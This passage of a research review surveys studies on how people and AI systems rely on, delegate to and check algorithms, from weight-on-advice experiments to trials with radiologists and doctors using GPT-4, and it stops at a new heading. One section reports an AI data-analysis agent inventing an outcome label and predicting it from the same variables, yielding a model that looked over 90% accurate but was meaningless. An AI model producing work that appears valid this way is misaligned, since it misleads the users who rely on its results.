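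weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163, and changes her guess to 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her first guess and the advice, so her weight on the advice is 0.45. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely.

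The researchers gave everyone the same advice and changed only its description. It was an average of many people's guesses, so they could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. The algorithm received more weight on every task:

| Task | Participants | Weight on algorithm | Weight on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart position of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
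| How attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The differences on the photograph and attraction tasks were 0.42 and 0.44 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small to medium. People who were more comfortable with numbers gave the algorithm slightly more weight on the photograph task, while age made no difference. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm less weight than other people's advice.

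The two sets of findings are compatible, because seeing a model make mistakes lowers people's willingness to use it, but that willingness often starts high. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the advice fail. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had not seen any predictions either preferred the model or were about evenly divided. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing people any predictions first, 66% of the 197 people who had to choose between the model and themselves bet on the model.

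The two teams also measured different things. A participant who moves a third of the way towards an algorithm's advice and a quarter of the way towards a person's has shown a preference for the algorithm, but she might still bet on her own answer if she had to choose between it and the algorithm's. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) later examined whether people will use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts.

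People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still severely under-rely on it. In a final experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one person's guess and the algorithm's advice as based on 314 people's guesses. Participants gave the single person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. The best weight is 0.5 for one equally accurate stranger's guess and close to 1 for an average of 314 people's guesses, so participants fell short by 0.26 with the person and by about 0.66 with the algorithm.

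The loss of accuracy can be calculated if people's errors are assumed to be independent, with no common bias. If a single guess has a mean squared error of 100, averaging it with one other guess reduces the error to 50. Giving the other guess a weight of only 0.24 reduces it to 64. With the average of 314 guesses, full weight would reduce the error to about 0.3, but a weight of 0.34 leaves it at 44. The algorithm's users end up more accurate but waste far more of the help available to them. Crowds often share a bias, so the actual waste would be smaller.

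### Subjective tasks and special cases

People also trust algorithms less, and rely on them less, for tasks that seem subjective. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) reports this finding based on four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) explains that consumers often expect algorithms to do badly at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion.

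How subjective a task seems can change. Boston University's research summary, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, describes a field study that advertised dating advice from an algorithm. People were more likely to click on versions of the advertisement that argued quantitative data was the best way to choose a partner. Castelo and colleagues also found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed to understand emotion more as humans do.

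This seems to conflict with the result on attraction, where people gave the algorithm more weight. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports a suggestion by Castelo and colleagues that it matters whom the decision is for. Logg and colleagues asked people to play matchmaker for a stranger, while many studies that find aversion ask people to decide for themselves. Having to predict a number may also have made romance seem more like a forecasting problem to the matchmakers. These experiments didn't directly test either explanation.

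In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that patients resisted medical AI because they thought it would overlook what was particular about their case. In one experiment, students were less likely to sign up for a free stress assessment when a computer would make the diagnosis than when a doctor would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate.

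This belief can be reasonable. An accuracy rate is an average across patients, and someone with a rare condition or an unusual history may doubt that it applies to her. As with suspected bias, she needs to know how the system and doctors compare on patients like her. But many people who feel that their case is special have an ordinary one, which a model based on thousands of earlier patients is well suited to judging.

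### Confidence in oneself and attachment to one's own answer

Decision theory suggests that overrating oneself is enough to make a person reject good advice. Dietvorst and colleagues varied how they calculated the bonus in one of their admissions studies, which had 206 participants. Some participants earned a dollar for every prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is much easier than coming within 5. They were more confident in themselves than everyone else was, averaging 3.20 on a five-point scale compared with 2.67. They were about as confident in the model as the others were, but less likely to choose it. An easier target helps the model too, so their extra confidence was a poor reason to choose their own predictions over the model's.

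Professional experience can also make people discount advice. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in American national security, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. On the three forecasting tasks, the two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the public was more accurate when it came from an algorithm.

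This result is weaker evidence about experts than it may appear. It rests on only three forecasts, so a single event can affect it greatly, and the advice for one of them was misleading. That advice put the chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016 at 12%, and sanctions were imposed in the last days of December. The professionals also discounted human advice, so their behaviour looks more like confidence in their own judgement than distrust of algorithms. Trials with doctors give better evidence on how professionals use AI advice in their own field.

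People may also prefer an answer simply because it is theirs. The closest test of this is Logg and colleagues' version of the airline task. Some participants chose between the model and another participant, and 88% chose the model. Others chose between the model and themselves, and only 66% chose the model. Both groups were equally confident in the model, and people were slightly more confident in themselves than in another participant (2.86 compared with 2.53).

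Participants made this choice before they had estimated anything or seen the data. They had no answer to become attached to, so the experiment shows a preference for their own judgement, which may partly reflect overconfidence. Earlier research reviewed by Logg and colleagues found that people who have already given an answer typically move it only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, when they should usually move it about halfway. Some refusals that look like algorithm aversion are therefore refusals to take anyone's advice.

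Ownership can't explain the effect of visible errors, though. In the study where people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, neither set was their own, yet seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it.

### What a meta-analysis adds

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results, and *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to explain why. Researchers at MIT and three Chinese universities combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people consider both whether an AI system is more capable than a human at the task and whether the task requires attention to an individual's circumstances.

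When people thought the AI system was more capable and saw no need for personal treatment, they preferred it by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other cases they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations (0.37 to 0.63). If one group rated an AI adviser and another rated a human, with normally distributed ratings, a gap of 0.50 favoring the human would mean that a random rating of the human was higher than a random rating of the AI about 64% of the time. With a gap of 0.27 favoring the AI, the AI's rating would be higher about 58% of the time.

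The results support older findings that people resist algorithms for personal matters. MIT Sloan's account of the research, *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate system for identifying skin cancer. But the results also contradict the claim that people are averse to algorithms in general. The same people may readily use an AI system to forecast share prices.

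The preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, and stronger when different groups rated the human and the AI system than when the same people rated both. It was also stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, which fits Dzindolet and colleagues' early finding that students praised an automated aid and then underused it. Opinion surveys may therefore overstate people's willingness to rely on AI.

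Aversion was greater in countries with higher levels of education and internet use. This doesn't show that educated individuals are more averse, because countries differ in many other ways. In Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, participants who were better with numbers gave the algorithm more weight.

The preference for humans in these data is often justified. The average of 0.50 includes cases where people thought the AI system was less capable than a human, and in some of those cases they were presumably right. The average also combines doubts about capability with a wish for personal treatment, so it doesn't measure how much each contributes. If the two-part explanation is right, doubts about capability should cause less aversion as systems improve and people notice the improvement, but the wish for personal treatment should change less.

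### Which refusals cost accuracy

Algorithm aversion, as defined at the start, requires an algorithm that does at least as well as the human. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments meet this condition. People who bet on themselves gave up about 22% of the bonus they could expect from the model in the first admissions study, and nearly 40% in the larger airline study. Logg and colleagues' experiment with the photograph also shows a loss, because the advice was within a pound of the truth and most people moved their estimates less than halfway towards it.

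Experiments with detection aids allow an even stricter comparison. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people an aid that was right 93% of the time and compared their results with seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their answers. Earlier research had found that people often do worse with such aids than a statistically ideal user would.

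A person may gain little by overruling an accurate aid, and only if she judges almost perfectly when to do so. Suppose someone checks images for targets, which appear in half of them, and is right 80% of the time alone. If she always accepts the verdict of an aid that is right 93% of the time, she will be right 93% of the time too. If her errors are independent of the aid's and she weighs her own evidence perfectly, overruling the aid only when she is very sure, she can reach at most about 94%. If she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she falls to 86.5%.

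Other experiments show a preference but don't show that it left people worse off. When more people click on one dating advertisement than another, the clicks don't show which would have led to a better partner. The students who preferred a doctor to an equally accurate computer lost no accuracy. Their choice might have been an error if the computer had been better, but the experiment tested whether people would resist a computer that was just as accurate.

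The same caution applies to surveys that ask people to choose between a human and an algorithm. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided across a range of settings. Many switched to the algorithm when they learned something about it, so they may have first chosen the human because they lacked information. Many others still chose the human. Their doubt was unwarranted if they had learned that the algorithm was more accurate and still expected it to make more errors. But some may have believed the figures and preferred a human for another reason, such as wanting someone to be accountable for the decision.

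## Laboratory experiments on delegating and interfering

People can look at advice before deciding whether to use it, but they have to decide whether to delegate before the agent has produced anything. They can base that decision only on their general impression of the agent and of themselves.

Suppose a user and an agent answer the same 100 questions. Both get 68 right, only the user gets another 7, only the agent gets another 22, and both miss the other 3. The agent is right 90% of the time and the user 75%, but she believes the agent is right only 60% of the time. If she must choose in advance who answers, she answers every question herself and gets 75 right. If she sees the agent's answers first, her low opinion of it matters only where the two disagree, and a good answer may change her mind. If she recognises the right answer in 20 of the 29 cases where only one of them is right, she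 gets 88 right.

With advice, she still has to work through all 100 questions herself, and this example doesn't count that effort. Delegating would save her the work, but only if she understands the agent well enough to risk it.

### Where the picture comes from

In the belief-updating experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who were generally more willing to trust automation gave higher first estimates of the assistant's accuracy, before they had any evidence about it. Each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust was associated with an estimate 8.4 percentage points higher, so someone at the top of the scale would start about 34 points above someone at the bottom when judging the same assistant.

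These estimates then predicted what people delegated. According to the published coefficients, someone who would delegate half the time would delegate about 55% of the time if her estimate of the assistant's accuracy rose by 10 points, and about 46% if her confidence in herself rose by 10 points. By this measure, self-confidence mattered nearly as much as beliefs about the assistant, which fits Lee and Moray's model of trust and self-confidence.

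The assistant was always worst at grammar and best at questions about pictures, so the effect of its accuracy can't be separated from the effect of the task. The researchers also measured people's beliefs without changing them directly, so the link between belief and delegation is a correlation.

### The same people making both decisions

In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, 23 experienced players worked with 16 agents over 24 matches. The players decided 387 times whether to let an agent answer on its own, and 1,440 times whether to use suggestions they could see.

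Teams handled the visible suggestions well. They missed 3.9% of their chances, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases. The published accuracy rates imply that these came to only about 20 and 10 answers, respectively, out of 1,440.

Each team saw suggestions from two agents. The missed chances were concentrated in cases where one agent repeated the team's own wrong answer and the other had the right one. Teams failed to switch to the right answer in 64.5% of these cases. This is under-reliance, but it is poor evidence of distrust in AI, because the team was siding with one agent against another.

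Teams found it harder to decide in advance. Gor and colleagues calculated when a team with perfect foresight would have muted each agent, and only 9% of mutings came at that moment. Another 73% came too late, often after the agent had already lost points. The remaining 18% came too early, by an average of almost 10 questions in a 20-question match. Teams therefore erred more often by trusting an agent too much, but their errors of too little trust lasted longer. A muted agent could not answer again for the rest of the match.

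The teams still earned 79% of the points they would have gained with perfect foresight, which is a harsh standard. They also had reason to be cautious, since the agents got 29.4% of their attempts wrong and the humans 20.0%. The agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting. Teams also muted agents more on topics where the agents were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning.

### Knowing which cases to hand over

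A person can have an accurate opinion of an agent and still delegate badly. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl, Gupta and Ketter, 2022) tested delegation between people and an AI system that classified images more accurately than they did. In one condition, people could pass images to the system, and in another, the system passed people the images it was least certain about.

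People and the AI system together classified images better than the system alone only when the system delegated to the people. This held even when those people were poor classifiers. People did not benefit from delegating to the system.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the system classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, getting 63 right of the 70 it is sure about but only 17 of the other 30. A person gets 70% right on images of either kind. If the system passes her the 30 doubtful images, she gets 21 right, and the total rises to 84. Someone who got only 60% right would still raise it to 81.

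Now suppose she does the delegating and passes on 30 images, but chooses them no better than at random. She gets 49 of her remaining 70 right and the system gets 24 of its 30, for a total of 73. Passing on all 100 would have given 80. If she had known which 70 images she would get right and passed on only the other 30, and the system was right on 80% of those, the total would have been 94.

Fügener and colleagues concluded that algorithm aversion could not explain the poor results. People seemed to welcome the system's help and followed a sensible strategy, but they could not tell which images they were likely to get wrong. The researchers call this a lack of metaknowledge, or knowledge of what one knows. People can lack it without overrating themselves on average, because someone may know that she gets 70 images in 100 right without knowing which 70.

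A researcher who counted only the images people kept could easily mistake this for distrust. But showing people more evidence of the system's accuracy would help only by persuading them to hand over nearly everything. To share the work well, they need to learn which images they tend to get wrong, or let the system decide which images to pass to them.

### The price of keeping a choice

Some people keep a task because they want to decide for themselves, even though they expect a worse result. To distinguish this preference from doubt about the agent, an experiment has to measure people's beliefs as well as their choices.

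*The Control Premium*, a 2014 paper by David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler, tested whether people would give up money to stay in control. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also separately estimated how likely they and their partner each were to get it right. Based on those estimates, participants who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control.

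Suppose a participant gives her partner a 70% chance of being right and herself 63%. With 10 dollars at stake, betting on herself lowers her expected winnings by 10%, from $7.00 to $6.30. She does not underrate her partner, and evidence that the partner is good would only confirm what she already believes.

Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot reported a similar result in 2017, in *The intrinsic value of choice*. Their participants kept control more often than was best for their earnings, whether they stood to gain or lose money. Overconfidence did not explain this, because the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for participants' own estimates of their ability. The data also suggested that participants knew their choices were costing them money.

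These results make it harder to infer distrust from behaviour. In the quiz experiment, people's stated beliefs did not explain 8.5 percentage points of the bets they placed on themselves. A researcher who saw only the bets would have concluded that people were more confident in themselves, or more doubtful of their partners, than they said they were. The 8.5-point figure assumes that people reported their beliefs accurately. A participant who understated her own chances out of modesty would seem to be paying for control when she was betting on what she believed.

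Owens and colleagues studied bets on other people, so the premium may be a different size for AI agents. Users might value control over an agent less because it does not compete with them for status. A user may also feel less in control of software than of a partner she can talk to. Wanting control can be a legitimate reason to keep a task, but the money lost by keeping it is still a cost of under-delegation.

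### Delegating more to AI than to people

If people are generally reluctant to hand work to machines, they should delegate less to an AI partner than to a human partner on the same job. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with a human or an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The AI agent could do almost everything a human partner could, including chatting, rewriting text and choosing images.

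People delegated 17% more work to AI agents than to human partners, and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. Participants did not learn until afterwards whether their partner was a human or an AI. Those who correctly guessed that they were working with an AI were more likely to delegate, whereas a general distrust of AI would have made them less likely to.

The experiment measured delegation as the partner's share of the text editing. In human pairs this share must average 50%, because the two partners' shares add up to 100%. The AI agent was prompted every ten seconds to decide whether to act, and it could insert a whole passage at once. Its larger share may therefore be partly due to its speed, since a participant may have found the text already written before deciding who should write it.

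The comparison also can't show whether people delegated enough. Ju and Aral point out that fairness norms discourage people from giving a human partner more than a fair share of the work. People could feel less restrained with an AI agent and still keep tasks that it would do better.

In this experiment, delegation helped with some parts of the work. Teams with an AI agent produced 50% more advertisements per person than human pairs, and independent raters gave their text higher marks, but the human pairs produced better images. Greater delegation was associated with better text and more similar advertisements, but not with better images. A participant would have divided the work sensibly by letting the agent write the text and choosing the images herself.

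### Operators who keep changing the plan

Mary Cummings, Andrew Clare and colleagues studied micromanagement in simulated missions where one operator supervises several unmanned vehicles. An automated planner assigns the vehicles to tasks such as searching an area or tracking a target. The operator can accept the current plan or ask for a new one, which may take vehicles off tasks they have already started.

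In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), Cummings, Clare and Hart varied how often the system prompted operators to consider a new plan. Frequent replanning increased operators' workload and made missions less successful. Operators who ignored the prompts and rapidly made new plans of their own also had higher workloads and worse results. Operators with a negative attitude towards unmanned aircraft tended to perform worse, while those with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the automated planner and perform better.

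Only some of these findings support causal conclusions. The researchers set the rate of the prompts, so they could attribute differences between the rates to the speed of replanning. But the operators decided whether to follow the prompts. An operator may have replanned often because the mission was already going badly, or because she was less skilled at the simulation. The results for attitudes and gaming experience are also correlations, because the researchers did not control those either.

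Later work makes it harder to say that distrust was the problem. In *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust on Performance in Multiple Robot Control* (2013), Gao, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings analysed a simulated search-and-rescue experiment in which operators took manual control of robots when they lost trust in the automated planner. Operators who rarely intervened performed worst. Those who intervened most often reported a higher workload but performed no better than those who intervened a moderate amount. These findings are also correlational.

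In a 2015 experiment, *Influencing Trust for Human–Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning gave three groups different information before their missions, designed to raise their trust in an automated planner, lower it or leave it unchanged. People who often played video games tended to trust the planner too much. Among them, those given the information designed to lower trust performed 10% better than those given the information designed to raise it.

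This study provides the best causal evidence of the three, and it shows a benefit from doubt. The benefit was in a subgroup that began with too much trust, so the study does not show that lowering trust helps operators in general. Together with the 2010 results, it suggests that an operator can harm a mission either by replanning constantly or by leaving a fallible planner alone.

### When taking part helps an AI agent

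The plan-then-execute experiment by He and colleagues shows in more detail where interference goes wrong. Of the 121 participants who could edit the assistant's plans, 104 changed at least one plan. Of the 124 who could approve its steps, 114 corrected or replaced at least one step.

The researchers then graded each plan from 1 (poor) to 5 (complete and correct). Some participants who edited a plan then left the assistant to carry it out, and others went on to approve each step:

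| Task | Assistant's plan | Edited, no step approval | Edited, with step approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Weekday alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Return flight | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The last three plans were already correct, so editing could only harm them. The first three all contained faults, but editing improved only one of them on average. The participants' main difficulty was therefore finding the fault. They had a button for splitting a step in two, which was the only correction the currency plan needed, but few ended up with both trades done correctly.

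Approving steps was more useful when the error appeared during execution, as with the unsuitable itineraries for Japan. Even there, more than three-quarters of the people who could have corrected the choice ended up with a wrong result. On the return flight, the assistant succeeded 98% of the time on its own, so people approving its steps had almost nothing to correct.

User involvement helps only when the agent has made an error that the user can recognise and still fix. Fixing errors in time was hard in this experiment because participants could not return to the plan once execution had begun. One participant said they would have preferred to test the plan, watch what happened and then revise it. User involvement might be more worthwhile in systems that allow this.

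Editing plans also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and people who edited a plan were less confident in it than people who simply received one. Taking part did not help people judge when to trust the assistant. Those who were generally more inclined to trust automation were slightly worse at telling correct results from wrong ones. The study does not show how often people interfere when they aren't offered an edit button. Records of everyday use are better evidence for that.

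### Close control without distrust

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed that the people who controlled an AI agent most closely were not the ones who trusted it least. They watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company spend 30 minutes on the same data-analysis task with the same agent.

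Before the session, each person rated their trust in AI and their willingness to delegate to it. The researchers classed 14 people as trusting and six as sceptical. According to the published profiles, five of the six sceptics nevertheless left the analysis to the agent. The sixth refused to build anything and completed none of the required work. The six people who steered the agent's method by hand were all in the trusting group, and five of them were experts in data analysis.

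Lack of expertise may explain why the sceptics relied on the agent. One designer said she felt uncomfortable asking the AI to do something she did not know how to do, but that she needed to. The experts could intervene because they had views about how to do the analysis. The study can't separate the effects of trust and expertise, because it had so few participants and the two rose together. It included only one sceptical expert, so it provides almost no evidence about what happens when a skilled person wrongly doubts an agent.

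Less expert participants also overstated their own involvement, rating it about one point higher on a five-point scale than the researchers later did. Experts' ratings were close to accurate. A survey asking the same people how closely they supervise AI agents would have overstated how much checking the less expert ones did.

In this study, the more the human led the work, the less of it was finished (a correlation of −0.59), but the better the person understood the result (0.73). Participants with a good understanding completed 30% of the required work on average, and the others 76%. If only completion matters, the participants who understood the result well micromanaged, but their close involvement may have been worthwhile if they had to defend the analysis to a manager or build on it the next day.

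Participants also had good reason to be careful with the agent. The task was to predict which employees would leave a company, but the data did not record who had left. Left to itself, the agent made up a "left the company" label from some of the variables, then used those same variables to predict it. The resulting model appeared to be more than 90% accurate but had learned nothing about who actually left. This error appeared in 11 of the 15 submissions that contained a working model, and none of the 11 participants who made those submissions noticed it.

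It is less certain that closer involvement prevented such errors. The paper's abstract states that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the results section reports no significant test that supports this. Participants who understood their work scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group this small. Prior trust was not significantly related to completeness or validity, but more trusting people finished the session more confident in their results and more satisfied with the AI.

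### AI agents that keep checking a partner

Experiments can also make an AI agent the checker. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) placed four agents in a survival game where they had to assemble a four-part password. Each agent solved one part and could not see the others' answers. Each started with four coins and could spend one to check another agent's part. Any agent could submit a password, which freed every surviving agent if it was correct and killed the submitter if it was wrong. If nobody submitted a password in a round, the game eliminated one agent at random.

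Three of the agents ran on the AI model Chen was testing. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could make it reliable or have it fail in chosen games. Chen measured trust by comparing how often a model checked its partners with and without memory of earlier games.

When the scripted partner was always right, four of the six models reduced their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash barely reduced its checking, from 6.2 checks per game to 5.7. Its agents kept an average of 0.86 coins per game, while the other five models' agents kept between 3.08 and 3.80. If the 5.7 checks are the total for three agents, each spent about 1.9 of its four coins on checking. They would have kept about 2.1 coins if they had always escaped, so they lost roughly another 1.2 by failing to escape.

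In games where the partner failed at some point in the series, the penalty for submitting nothing caused 99% of deaths among Flash's agents. The other 1% came from misplaced trust, when agents submitted a wrong password. But the penalty was the main cause of death for every model, accounting for 68% of deaths even for GPT-5.1, which scored best. The rules made this likely because they punished every round without a decision.

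The results also don't show that a model has to build up trust to do well. GPT-5.4-mini checked little to begin with and reduced its checking only slightly when its partner was reliable, from 1.9 checks per game to 1.2, yet it kept more coins than two models that cut their checking much more sharply. With a reliable partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as the best model, but it fell to last or second-last among the other five in most scenarios where the partner failed.

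The spacing of the failures affected later suspicion. After the partner failed in two consecutive games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at that partner. When the two failures came four games apart, the share was 24%, about what an even spread of checks would give. The number of failures alone hardly justifies the difference, although a run of failures can be a sign of a lasting fault.

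The agents in this game were equal teammates, so none supervised the others as a manager or user would. Flash was one of the two smaller models, and it may have played badly for reasons unrelated to trust. Chen ran only five series per model with the always-reliable partner, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic.

The game mainly illustrates for human supervisors that checking a partner with a good record can do more harm than good when delay has serious consequences. A vehicle operator under time pressure is in a somewhat similar position. But someone who leaves an agent's draft unapproved overnight usually loses only a few hours, and may have a duty to check it, which no agent in the game had. The experiment can't show how often people keep checking a proven agent, or whether they do so because they doubt it.

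## Trials with doctors and other professionals

Most people in the laboratory experiments were students or online volunteers with no training in the task. Professionals can add more to an agent's work and have better grounds for overruling it, so trials with doctors and recruiters are a fairer test of whether distrust makes a team perform worse. However, the stakes in these trials are usually lower than in real work, because most use written cases or old records and no patient's treatment depends on the answer.

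A professional working with an agent can fall short of their best joint result in three ways: by rejecting correct advice, accepting wrong advice, or using the agent badly, for example by asking a vague question or leaving out a test result. Accepting wrong advice can't explain a score below the agent's own, because the agent alone would have made the same mistake. Only rejecting correct advice can be a sign of unwarranted distrust, and it isn't proof, since people also reject correct advice because they don't recognise that it's correct.

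### Radiologists who underweighted the AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several findings and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's predictions, both or neither. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

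Given one patient with a finding and one without, the AI system gave the higher probability to the one with the finding 85% of the time. By this measure it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' estimates would have raised the figure to 88%.

The radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's predictions, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

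To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' estimates for the same patient with and without the AI's prediction. They used log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a finding is present, because independent pieces of evidence can then simply be added together. In simplified form, their model is

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds beforehand.

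A radiologist who combined the AI's evidence with her own view correctly would give each a weight of 1, as long as the AI's evidence included only what was new to her. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own view a weight of 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 50%, and the AI gives a score that is nine times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it. If this evidence is new to her, she should raise her estimate to 90%. With a weight of 0.26, she raises it only to about 64%.

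The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a finding occurs in 20% of patients, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI predicts 30%. If that prediction were independent evidence, she should raise her estimate, because 30% is above the usual rate. But the prediction is based on the same shadow, and may mean that the AI rated the shadow less suspicious than she did, in which case she should lower her estimate. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them.

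These two mistakes have different effects. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that a person whose only mistake is giving an AI too little weight will still make better decisions with it than without it, because she moves in the right direction, though not far enough. They also fitted a version of the model in which radiologists gave the AI about half the proper weight and made no other mistake. The published estimates imply that such radiologists would have achieved about 70% of the possible improvement. That version fits the data less well, so the 70% is a rough figure. Underweighting can't explain why the AI made some readings worse, which happened when the AI was unsure and when the radiologists had already been confident that a finding was absent.

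Underweighting is a form of under-reliance, but it doesn't prove that the radiologists doubted the AI. They had seen figures on its accuracy and 50 examples of its output, and in a survey at the end only 16% called it inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists had a wrong idea of how the AI worked or combined the evidence badly. The laboratory experiments found that people also give too little weight to advice from other people. A cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

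### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to work out whether the case should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who can see the prediction. Their main example was airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs 10 dollars and an AI prediction costs nothing.

If a missed finding costs less than 100 dollars, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should read 51% of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division of cases between the AI and radiologists makes fewer costly errors than radiologists working alone, and it saves 4.90 dollars of their time per case. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to show them the prediction in every case they read.

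According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026), Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, has proposed a variation in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. The clinicians see the AI's prediction only when they are unsure.

On these figures, a radiologist who insists on reading the cases that the AI is sure about is under-delegating under either plan. But radiologists may read cases differently once they know that the system sends them only the doubtful ones, and the experiment did not test this. The AI system also dates from 2019, and its accuracy affects which cases it should handle alone.

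### Doctors with a chatbot

The radiologists were only given a prediction, but doctors who use a chatbot also have to decide what to ask it. That makes it harder to tell why a doctor and a chatbot do badly together.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders, who did not know which doctors had access to it, scored the possible diagnoses each doctor listed, the evidence given for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

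Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit remains possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The doctors' total scores don't show how many points they lost by ignoring good advice and how many they lost for other reasons. Goh and colleagues suggested that differences in prompting might explain the gap between the doctors and GPT-4 working alone. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, while the doctors wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot at most once. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test this explanation or the others proposed, such as doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

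A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), used the same cases and scoring to test a different way of working with the AI. It gave 70 doctors a customised version of GPT-4, and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case, so they were unlikely to leave anything out. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering, while others answered first and then received the AI's analysis with a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with their own.

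The table lists these two trials and a 2026 trial in nephrology, the treatment of kidney disease. The nephrology trial used different cases and scoring, so its percentages can be compared only with each other.

| Trial | AI model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
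| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |
| Nephrology, 2026 | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

(Everett and colleagues give 90% for the AI alone in their abstract and 87% in their results.)

The new procedure removed most of the gap without a newer generation of model, which suggests that many of the doctors in the earlier trial had used GPT-4 badly. However, the comparison is imperfect because different doctors took part. The summary of disagreements may also have made correct advice harder to dismiss, so part of the improvement could have come from doctors rejecting less of it. The 75% comes from doctors' first answers, which they then revised with the AI, and a second look may have helped even without the AI.

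Before the session, 91% of the doctors said they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning, and afterwards 99% did. In the group where doctors answered first, the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced its analysis. A doctor who starts with a wrong diagnosis may then get less useful advice and have no reason to suspect it.

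### Correct advice that kidney specialists rejected

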